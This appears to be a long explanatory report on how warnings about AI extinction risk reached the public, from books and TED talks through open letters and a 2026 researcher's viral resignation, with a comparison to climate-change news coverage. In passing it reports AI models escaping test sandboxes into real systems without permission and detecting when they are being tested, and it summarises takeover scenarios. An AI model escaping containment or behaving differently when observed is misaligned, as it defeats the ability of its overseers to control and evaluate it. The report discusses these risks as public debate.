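David Leslie, reviewing Russell's book for *Nature*, objected to its example of a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, because he struggled to see any intelligence in such a machine. Mitchell similarly argued in her *New York Times* piece that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and values. They have a point about common sense, since a machine that understood so little about people would probably be bad at many other things. But it is possible to understand what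 people value without caring about it, as swindlers do, and Russell's argument only requires a machine that doesn't care.

### Tegmark, Ord and MacAskill

Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0* (August 2017) for a wider public. He distinguished three stages of life by what a living thing can redesign. Bacteria can't redesign themselves during their lives, people can change their "software" by learning, and life at the third stage could change its hardware too. He opened with a story in which a secretive company builds a superhuman AI, earns a fortune with it and gradually takes over the world. He then described a range of possible futures, some pleasant, and asked readers which they would want. Barack Obama put the book on his list of favourites for 2018.

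Ord's *The Precipice* (March 2020) covers all existential risks and gives AI only one section of one chapter. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He estimated the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, and the risk from climate change at one in a thousand. By his figures, AI was about a hundred times as likely as climate change to end or permanently cripple humanity, yet newspapers were giving climate far more space. The figures were his best guesses, and he warned readers not to take them as precise. They also exclude any harm from climate change that humanity could recover from.

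In *What We Owe the Future* (August 2022), a *New York Times* bestseller, MacAskill argued that people alive today should care much more about those who will live in the distant future. He worried about AI mainly because whoever controlled it might be able to fix their own values in place permanently. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes this outcome, even if nobody dies. The book presented AI as one danger among several, alongside engineered diseases, war and the collapse of civilisation.

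### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that spent about two decades on technical research before turning to public warnings. They argue that doom is the default outcome, a possibility Bostrom had raised as a question in a chapter title of *Superintelligence*.

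They argued that companies grow modern AI more than they design it. Engineers train a network by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody can read those numbers to find out what the system is trying to do. They thought training could make a system competent but could not give it a chosen goal, and that the goal it ended up with was "vanishingly unlikely" to match what people want. They expected people to then lose to it much as they lose to the chess program Stockfish, where the outcome is predictable even though the moves are not. They wanted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

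The argument is weakest on goals. Training clearly changes how a system behaves, but the dispute is about whether it shapes the system's goals reliably enough. "Vanishingly unlikely" is a very confident answer to a question researchers are still working on. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier traced the basic story to blogs and papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008, and noted that many researchers who had joined the field since did not accept it.

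The book entered the *New York Times* combined print and e-book non-fiction list at number seven and the hardcover non-fiction list at number eight, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post. One commenter was puzzled because the book had few Amazon reviews. The lists rank books by a week's sales without giving totals, and a book can reach them with sales in the thousands. Before publication, one supporter had put pre-orders at about 5,000.

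The authors' interviews probably reached far more people than the book. In an appeal to donors for $6 million, MIRI (2025) reported millions of views for their appearances, which included Ezra Klein's podcast and Hank Green's YouTube channel. It also reported that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned. It said mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, but it gave no count.

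Reviews were sharply divided. *The Guardian* made it book of the day, while Stephen Marche in the *New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual. In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron found it extremely readable but thought its argument "fatally flawed". He suggested people would do better to work on "problems of science fact" such as climate change.

### Talks and lectures

Bostrom (2015) condensed his book into a talk of about sixteen minutes, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, for TED, a conference series that puts its short talks online for free. He said that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On the scale that matters for AI, he argued, the two are almost in the same place, so a machine that caught up with the village idiot would soon pass Einstein.

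He also reported a survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Haas (2015), summarising the talk for the Future of Life Institute, gave these as dates for superintelligence instead, a much stronger claim.

An undated copy of TED's page for Bostrom's talk shows 4,632,705 views, and the talk had another 2.7 million on YouTube, also at an unknown date. The two counts may overlap, and both include people who stopped watching early. Half the total would still be a very large audience for a philosopher, and almost certainly many more people than bought his book.

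In his June 2016 TED talk, Sam Harris argued that people will eventually build machines much more intelligent than they are, even if progress is slow, as long as three assumptions hold: intelligence is a matter of processing information, people will keep improving their machines, and human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. He said his audience would not have enjoyed a talk telling them that their grandchildren would starve in a famine caused by climate change, but that "death by science fiction" is fun. He worried that people could believe his argument and still not feel that anything was wrong.

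In his 2017 TED talk, Russell presented his three principles. One of his examples was a household robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the cat for the children, because nobody has told it that the cat matters more as a pet than as food. The talks by Harris and Russell have each had more than a million views.

In 2021 Russell also gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's most prestigious lecture series. He was the first computer scientist to do so, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he founded. Radio 4 broadcast the four lectures weekly from 1 December 2021. The last was about how people can keep control of increasingly capable AI, and BBC Radio 4's *AI* (2021) lists a repeat of it in March 2022.

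The other three lectures covered the field in general, weapons and jobs, so listeners heard about more than extinction. Leszkiewicz (2021), in *This year's Reith Lectures ask*, found the lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying". She began her *New Statesman* review with a joke about "robot overlords", but she described the example of social media at most length. Designers had set their algorithms to maximize clicks, expecting them to show people what they liked. According to Russell, the algorithms instead learned to change the users, because people with more extreme preferences are easier to predict. This example applies his argument about fixed objectives to software that most of his listeners used, whereas Bostrom had no comparable example from everyday life.

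### Essays and YouTube channels

Tim Urban, who writes and illustrates the blog *Wait But Why*, published a two-part essay on superintelligence in January 2015. He drew heavily on Bostrom and illustrated the argument with stick figures and graphs. In his best-known example, a small company builds a machine called Turry to practise handwriting by copying out a friendly note to customers. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and covers the planet with perfectly written notes. Musk recommended the essay on Twitter. Urban was funnier than Bostrom and much easier to read. However, he kept the assumption that AI would surpass people very quickly, and gave less space to the reasons for doubting it.

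Since then, several YouTube channels have specialised in the subject. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch, September 2025) estimated how long people had spent watching them. It multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that the average viewer watched a third of the video, unless the creator had sent better data. The total for Robert Miles, a British video-maker who had been explaining AI safety for about ten years, was about 31.6 million viewer-minutes. The same method gives about 25 million for Bostrom's single TED talk, counting only views on TED's site.

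Miles's audience may matter more than its size suggests. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety video-makers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of his videos. But these people were already interested in AI safety, so their answers don't show how well known he was to anyone else. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel in the comparison, and had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

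These are rough estimates. One of the creators replied that his own viewing figures were wrong by a factor of ten, that people watch far less than a third of a long podcast, and that some channels pay to promote their episodes. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for its whole YouTube channel. Three films about killer drones and nuclear war accounted for about 12 million of those views, and the podcast itself had about one million.

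### Two documentaries

Chris Paine, who had made *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, released *Do You Trust This Computer?* in April 2018. Musk, Russell, Tegmark and Barrat appeared in it. DocPlay's listing also names Ng and Horvitz, who had publicly played down the danger. Paine spent part of the film on more immediate problems, such as what smartphones and social networks do with people's data. In the film, Musk warned that an AI could become an immortal dictator from which people would never escape.

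Musk also paid to make the film free to watch online during its opening weekend. BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018) quotes him as saying that it was important for a lot of people to see it. The offer ran until Saturday midnight according to BroadwayWorld, but through Sunday according to GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"*. Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie* reported that Musk had sent the link to his 21 million Twitter followers, but the number who watched the whole 78-minute film was certainly much smaller.

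*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* had a bigger launch. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would inherit. He interviewed people who expected a catastrophe, including Yudkowsky, and then enthusiasts. He also interviewed the heads of leading AI companies, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

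Critics generally liked *The AI Doc*, which has a score of 86% from 57 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes (Apple TV, 2026). The linguist Emily Bender, who appears in the film, did not like it. Muldowney and Bender (2026) called it a vehicle for hype in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*. They objected that Roher had built it around the pessimists and the enthusiasts, who both assume that AI will be enormously powerful. Bender thought he should have questioned that assumption.

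Few people saw *The AI Doc* (2026) in the cinema. It took $1,271,825 in the United States, about half of it in the opening weekend, according to The Numbers. *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about Al Gore's lectures on climate change, took about $24 million there, 19 times as much. If tickets averaged about $6.50 in 2006 and perhaps $12 now, Gore's film sold around 3.7 million and *The AI Doc* roughly 100,000.

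The comparison is a little unfair to Roher, because many people now wait to watch documentaries at home. In September 2026 the film arrived on Netflix and other services. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it. The centre's co-founders appear in the film. Like Musk's 21 million followers, the figure is a potential audience.

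### Why a large audience doesn't produce steady coverage

A million more people could watch Bostrom's talk without any newspaper publishing an extra story. Books and films produce some articles, but most appear around the release. Of twelve reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in publications including the *New York Times*, *Wired* and the *New Statesman*, ten appeared between 27 August and 28 September 2025. Editors have a reason to review a book while it is new, but a month later its argument is the same and they have nothing to report unless something else has happened.

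Other climate news helped Gore's film. The UN's climate panel published a major report in early 2007, and reporters also had summits, storms and new temperature records to cover. *The AI Doc* got some similar help later in 2026. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) is an 8 October interview with Roher and Tristan Harris, one of the centre's co-founders, more than six months after the film opened. The programme's introduction mentioned hacks carried out with AI and other incidents since the film's release.

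According to Khatchadourian, Bostrom's supporters compared *Superintelligence* to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. But Carson was writing about chemicals that farmers and local authorities were already spraying, so a reporter in almost any American town could look for dead birds. In 2014, nobody could look for harm from superintelligence in a similar way.

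## How did the warning reach the front page after 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than four months after Barten wrote his comment. By the end of January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users. People who had only read about capable machines could now talk to one, and editors had a reason to cover AI every week. Over the next four years, the warning increasingly came from people who had built the technology.

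### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. They also raised questions about propaganda and jobs, and asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization", whereas the institute's 2015 letter had mentioned only "potential pitfalls".

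More than a thousand people had signed the letter when the press reported on it a week later, and over 30,000 eventually did. The signers included Musk, Wozniak, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. Reuters began its headline with "Elon Musk and others", again leaving the AI researchers unnamed.

No laboratory paused. A critic suggests in AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that a pause may never have been the aim, and that talk of future dangers distracted politicians from discrimination and deepfakes while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The suspicion is reasonable in Musk's case, because he founded an AI company that same month. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, so the letter is poor evidence of a strategy by the leading companies.

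Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. At a White House briefing the next day, people laughed when a Fox News reporter read out the line about everyone dying and asked the press secretary whether she agreed.

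### Hinton and the extinction statement

Fewer people laughed at Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI and who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google. He had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He left so he could speak freely about the risk, as Lichtenberg recalled in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

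A few days later, Hinton compared AI with climate change in an interview with Reuters. He said he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He reasoned that people knew what to do about climate change, which was to stop burning carbon, but not what to do about AI. This is a good argument for starting research early. It doesn't show that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe, though a reader of the headline might easily have thought he meant that. He also called the proposed pause "utterly unrealistic".

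On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Gates and the heads of the three leading AI companies (Altman, Amodei and Hassabis) signed it, but LeCun did not. Reporters could quote the reference to extinction directly, whereas in 2015 they had read extinction into a letter that never mentioned it.

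The sentence did not mention climate change, although Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, was among the signatories. It also did not explain how AI might kill people or propose any particular measure against it. This made it easy for people who disagreed about much else to sign together, and it allowed chief executives to sign while continuing to build AI systems.

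### The quieter years

Governments responded first. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed there that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had taken part in the dismissal. He resigned in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, with whom he ran the company's work on controlling future systems. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw these events as a quarrel inside a company that had nothing to do with them.

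In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter. They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, but they asked for whistleblower protection. This gave reporters a story about employment rules. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2024), which suggested academics for journalists to interview about the letter, quoted a *Washington Post* summary that led with transparency and whistleblower protection. The first expert it suggested was a law professor.

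By early 2025 some governments had changed their tone too. At the Paris summit that February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute published another appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, a month after Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The organisers had clearly looked for people who agreed on little else, and the names were again a large part of the news. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed this statement, which would have required them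 to stop developing superintelligence.

### What had changed by the summer of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". ABC's Good Morning America spent nearly four minutes on him in *Top AI researcher warns 'world is in peril'* (2026), but the story soon dropped out of the news.

Reporters then had events they could cover without quoting a prediction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists several involving Anthropic. In February the company abandoned a part of its safety policy that it had promised to follow regardless of what its competitors did. In April a version of its Mythos model got out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment. In June the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

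That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). One victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The AI newsletter Obsolete dates the start of a long run of alarming AI news to that attack.

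In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the development of AI. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, puts the number of signatories at about 1,400, perhaps because more people signed later.

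Nobody died in these incidents, and they fall far short of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. For that, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it was doing and resisting attempts to switch it off. But the report came out in February, before the summer's break-outs, and getting past the barriers around a test is at least a small example of the danger it describes.

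### Jacob Coxon resigns

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither was acting responsibly because both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" before long.

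The most quoted post was about his colleagues. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said executives chose careful words for the press, but he heard them express fear in private.

Coxon's main claim was about what people in the industry believed. Like Musk in his remarks at MIT, he said little in his posts about how AI would kill anyone. But Coxon's colleagues could say at once whether he had described them correctly, whereas outsiders had no way to check Musk's guess.

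Some reports overstated Coxon's claim. Gilmour (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher's Apocalyptic Warning That AI May 'Kill Us All' Sends Chills*, called it an "apocalyptic prediction", though Coxon had written "could". Coxon had also written about "the people building AI" as if they all agreed, though he evidently didn't think they did. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the website of the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly, summarises his view that many OpenAI employees had not fully grasped the possible consequences.

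According to the same article, he urged researchers to stop treating the race as inevitable and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable if companies and governments could not agree to slow down.

Coxon gave more details to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the next day. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he must have spent most of his three years at OpenAI. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

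Axios called him a whistleblower, though he reported no specific wrongdoing. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to. He also said that models could now detect when people were testing them, which had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact" of his work. This ability makes Bostrom's treacherous turn harder to rule out.

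### How many people saw it

News reports gave very different figures for Coxon's audience, partly because they counted different posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views for the "kill us all" post after two days. The opening post, in which he announced that he had resigned, had more than 115 million views by 9 September according to Axios, and 169 million by 13 September according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog.

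Huamani wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. That is probably too high, because X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. It also counts people who scrolled past without reading. But the same faults affect every post on X, so a comparison with earlier resignations is still useful. Lichtenberg gives these figures:

| Who resigned | When | Views on X |
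|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

### The people who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, known as alignment, replied to the "kill us all" post 83 minutes later. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and confirmed that he and his colleagues sincerely thought AI "could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. After two days his reply had 40.2 million views, far more than the post he was answering.

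Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than the claim he was supporting. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, about three years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Someone could accept Hubinger's estimate and still think Coxon's deadline is far too soon.

Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior people were generally more worried. His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that his job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but he saw several ways for AI to go badly and found the pace "frankly terrifying".

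Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI, now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined in within the week. He wrote that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but his own plan was for Anthropic to keep building, paddo reported.

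These replies are strong evidence that many senior people in the industry took extinction seriously, but weaker evidence of how common that view was, because people who agreed had a popular post to reply to, while those who thought it was nonsense may have kept quiet. The replies are even weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate, but he has also told CNN, according to Axios, that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

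### Politicians, investors and television

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, on the left of the Senate, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP wanted to ban the development of "out-of-control" models. The British government was more reserved. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* quotes the Cabinet Office as saying of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone".

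Jon Favreau, a former Obama speechwriter, and Bill Ackman, a billionaire investor who supports Trump, both replied with one word, "Concerning". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" in favour of passing the AI Kill Switch Bill. Patrick Bet-David, a conservative podcaster, thought the race was probably inevitable because no country would trust its enemies to stop. Gilmour had collected these replies by the following morning. Most expressed alarm and few mentioned a policy, so left and right agreed mainly that the post was worrying.

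The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The Pentagon was ending its dealings with Anthropic at the time, so he was not a neutral critic. It had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and planned to move the rest by the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The White House and some critics of the technology industry questioned the motives behind the warnings, according to Kurtz's Fox News media column, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026).

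ABC's Good Morning America ran a 91-second item, *Insiders' new AI warning* (2026), the morning after Coxon's posts. That was less than half the time ABC had given Sharma in February. That evening, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that today's models scared him less than the idea of AI making itself more intelligent.

Coverage then grew, and on Monday 14 September, six days after the resignation, ABC and NBC both led their evening news with the dangers of AI. Bonilla (2026) called AI the "consensus top story" that evening in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published on NewsBusters, a conservative site that exists to criticise the mainstream press. He thought ABC and NBC were spreading hysteria and preferred CBS, which in his view let viewers decide for themselves. His judgement of the tone is partisan, but which story came first is a matter of fact.

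### Why this warning spread

More senior people had already given much the same warning. On PBS NewsHour, Geoff Bennett asked Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* why this one had received so much attention. Ramkumar first said that Coxon was leaving the industry and no longer had "skin in the game", then mentioned the severity of the claims and recent cases of AI systems hacking companies. His first answer was not quite true, because Coxon had OpenAI shares, and it can't be the whole explanation, since Hinton had left the industry too.

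Lichtenberg emphasised public anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. When Hinton left Google, they were hardly a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved to restrict data centres. People who already disliked the industry were presumably more willing to believe warnings about it. But none of these figures show that the people who worried about electricity prices also worried about extinction.

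He also suggested a less flattering explanation, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Small accidents, such as who shares a post first, can decide which of several similar warnings spreads widely. This process works equally well for true and false claims, so Coxon's huge audience is no reason to think he was more likely to be right than Sharma.

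The accidents may have mattered less than this suggests, because the earlier warnings weren't that similar. Lichtenberg called Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the line he quoted from it is about a company's priorities. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. Coxon wrote "kill us all" and gave a date, which readers can understand without knowing what a safety culture is.

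The quick replies from inside Anthropic probably helped most. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) said the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it. Reporters could now write that the person in charge of making Anthropic's AI safe agreed with Coxon. If Anthropic had publicly called Coxon a junior employee who had misunderstood his colleagues, they would have had an ordinary dispute to cover.

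### From famous outsiders to company insiders

Hawking's and Musk's fame made their warnings news in 2014. Coxon was unknown to the public, and Gizmodo noted that his Wikipedia article appeared the day after his posts. Reporters were interested in him because of where he had worked, and most headlines called him an "Anthropic researcher" without giving his name.

The change began in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. The main objection in 2015 had been that physicists and entrepreneurs were frightening people about a field they didn't work in. That objection didn't apply to Hinton, the company heads or Evan Hubinger, who all worked in AI.

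Insiders face a different problem, because they can be suspected of warning about AI for financial gain. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of getting through safely, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still feel that way once the shares were on sale. Still, predicting that everyone might die seems an odd way to attract investors, and it invites the regulation that companies usually try to avoid. Coxon gave up a significant amount of money, though someone who had already worked at OpenAI could probably afford to.

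Insiders can say what the latest models do in tests and whether their employer has a plan for controlling better ones. Working at Anthropic gives less of an advantage in judging whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because that depends on machines nobody has built yet.

### From September to December 2026

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act before the end of September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that they believe lead to it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. This goes much further than the six-month pause proposed in 2023, which was to be voluntary at first.

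Reporters were still writing about the bill two months later. In November, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticised the bill for covering systems that already existed. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Coxon had told CNN that he feared such AI most.

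In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban, *Newsweek* reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. His bill had not become law.

The subject therefore stayed in the news for at least three months, much longer than after Sharma's resignation. It had probably slipped from the top of the evening bulletins, but coverage no longer depended on one man's posts. Reporters can return to a bill whenever a sponsor makes a speech or an opponent attacks it. They have had that kind of continuing story on climate change for decades, but never got one from the warnings of 2014.

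## How much news coverage does climate change get, and what drives it?

Climate change accounts for about 1% to 3% of stories in large American outlets, but a big newspaper still mentions it hundreds of times a year. Coverage has fallen far below its 2021 record. The best evidence comes from MeCCO, the observatory at Boulder, which has worldwide figures going back to 2004.

### How MeCCO counts

Every month, MeCCO's researchers search news archives and count the articles that mention "climate change" or "global warming", or the same phrases in 13 other languages. According to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025), they monitored 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries. They look for broad geographic coverage, high circulation and reliable archive access, project leader Max Boykoff explains in University of Colorado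 Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). *United States Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (Boykoff, Bruns and colleagues, 2026) counts five American papers separately: the *Washington Post*, *Wall Street Journal*, *New York Times*, *USA Today* and *Los Angeles Times*.

Any article that contains either phrase counts, even an opinion column. Chris Mooney, a former *Washington Post* climate reporter, asked MeCCO's researchers and other academics about the method's weaknesses. Mooney points out in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (2025) that MeCCO publishes raw counts, not shares of stories, so its numbers would fall as newspapers shrink even if editors were just as interested in climate change as before.

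The two search phrases also miss some climate stories. James Painter of Oxford's Reuters Institute told Mooney that British papers had been writing about the country's disputed "net zero" target, sometimes without using either phrase. Rogelio Fernández-Reyes, one of MeCCO's researchers, replied under Mooney's article that adding terms such as "greenhouse gases" and "climate crisis" changed the count for Spanish newspapers by 11.9% between 2000 and 2024. This error is modest and would distort the trend only if journalists' vocabulary had shifted during those years.

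MeCCO doesn't count social media, newsletters or non-profit sites such as Inside Climate News, although Mooney thinks climate reporting is growing fastest in specialised, local and non-profit outlets. It has no sources in Mandarin or Swahili. The list of outlets also changes a little from year to year. *World Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2004-2026* (Aoyagi, Appelgren and colleagues, 2026) lists 127 sources in 58 countries. Despite the dataset's limits, Mike Schäfer, a communication researcher in Zurich who doesn't work on the project, told Mooney he knew of no better one with the same reach and time span.

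### The curve since 2004

The graph shows two periods of high coverage, from 2007 to 2009 and from 2019 to 2023, with a dip in 2020 during the pandemic. MeCCO ranks 2021 as the busiest year, followed by 2022, 2023 and 2019. The year 2007 ranks fifth, just ahead of 2009, the year of the Copenhagen climate summit, though people often describe 2009 as the first peak. No year from 2010 to 2018 is in the top ten, not even 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

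Worldwide coverage of climate change in 2025 was 14% lower than in 2024 and 38% lower than in the record year of 2021, so 2024 was already about 28% below the record. (A summary box in MeCCO's review gives the 38% figure for 2024, but this must be a mistake, because the main text gives it for 2025.) Despite the fall, 2025 still ranked tenth of 22 years, above every year from 2010 to 2018.

The fall then got steeper. Coverage in March 2026 was 38% lower than in March 2025, according to MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026). MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026) reported that coverage over the first half of the year was just under 32% lower than a year earlier, but only 13% lower in June. MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026) put August just 2% below August 2025, and the first eight months together 25% below the same period in 2025. If the last four months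 of 2026 matched those of 2025, coverage for the year would be roughly half the 2021 level.

### American websites and television

FAIR, a progressive group that criticises the American press, measured the share of stories containing "climate change" in Media Cloud's collection of 248 national news sites. Using a share keeps the results from being distorted when newspapers shrink and publish fewer stories. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that the share was 2.4% in 2021, 1.3% in 2025 and 1.1% in the first three months of 2026. The monthly share was highest in October 2021, just before the UN summit in Glasgow, at 3.4%, and lowest in January 2026, at just under 1%.

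The share fell too much for shrinking newsrooms to be the main reason for the American decline. Journalists didn't simply switch to stronger language either, because the share of stories using "climate crisis" also fell, from 0.4% in 2021 to 0.1% in early 2026. FAIR didn't test milder substitutes such as "clean energy", so a change of vocabulary could still explain some of the fall.

Media Matters, another progressive watchdog, timed climate segments on the three big commercial broadcast networks for *How broadcast TV networks covered climate change in 2025*. ABC, CBS and NBC together aired 505 minutes (about 8 hours) in 2025, down from 771 minutes in 2024 and about 23 hours in 2022. ABC's main evening programme spent nine minutes on climate in 2025.

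| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 against 2024 | 2025 against the peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeCCO | Articles worldwide | −14% | −38% (2021) |
| FAIR, in Truthdig | Stories on 248 US news sites | About −32% | −46% (2021) |
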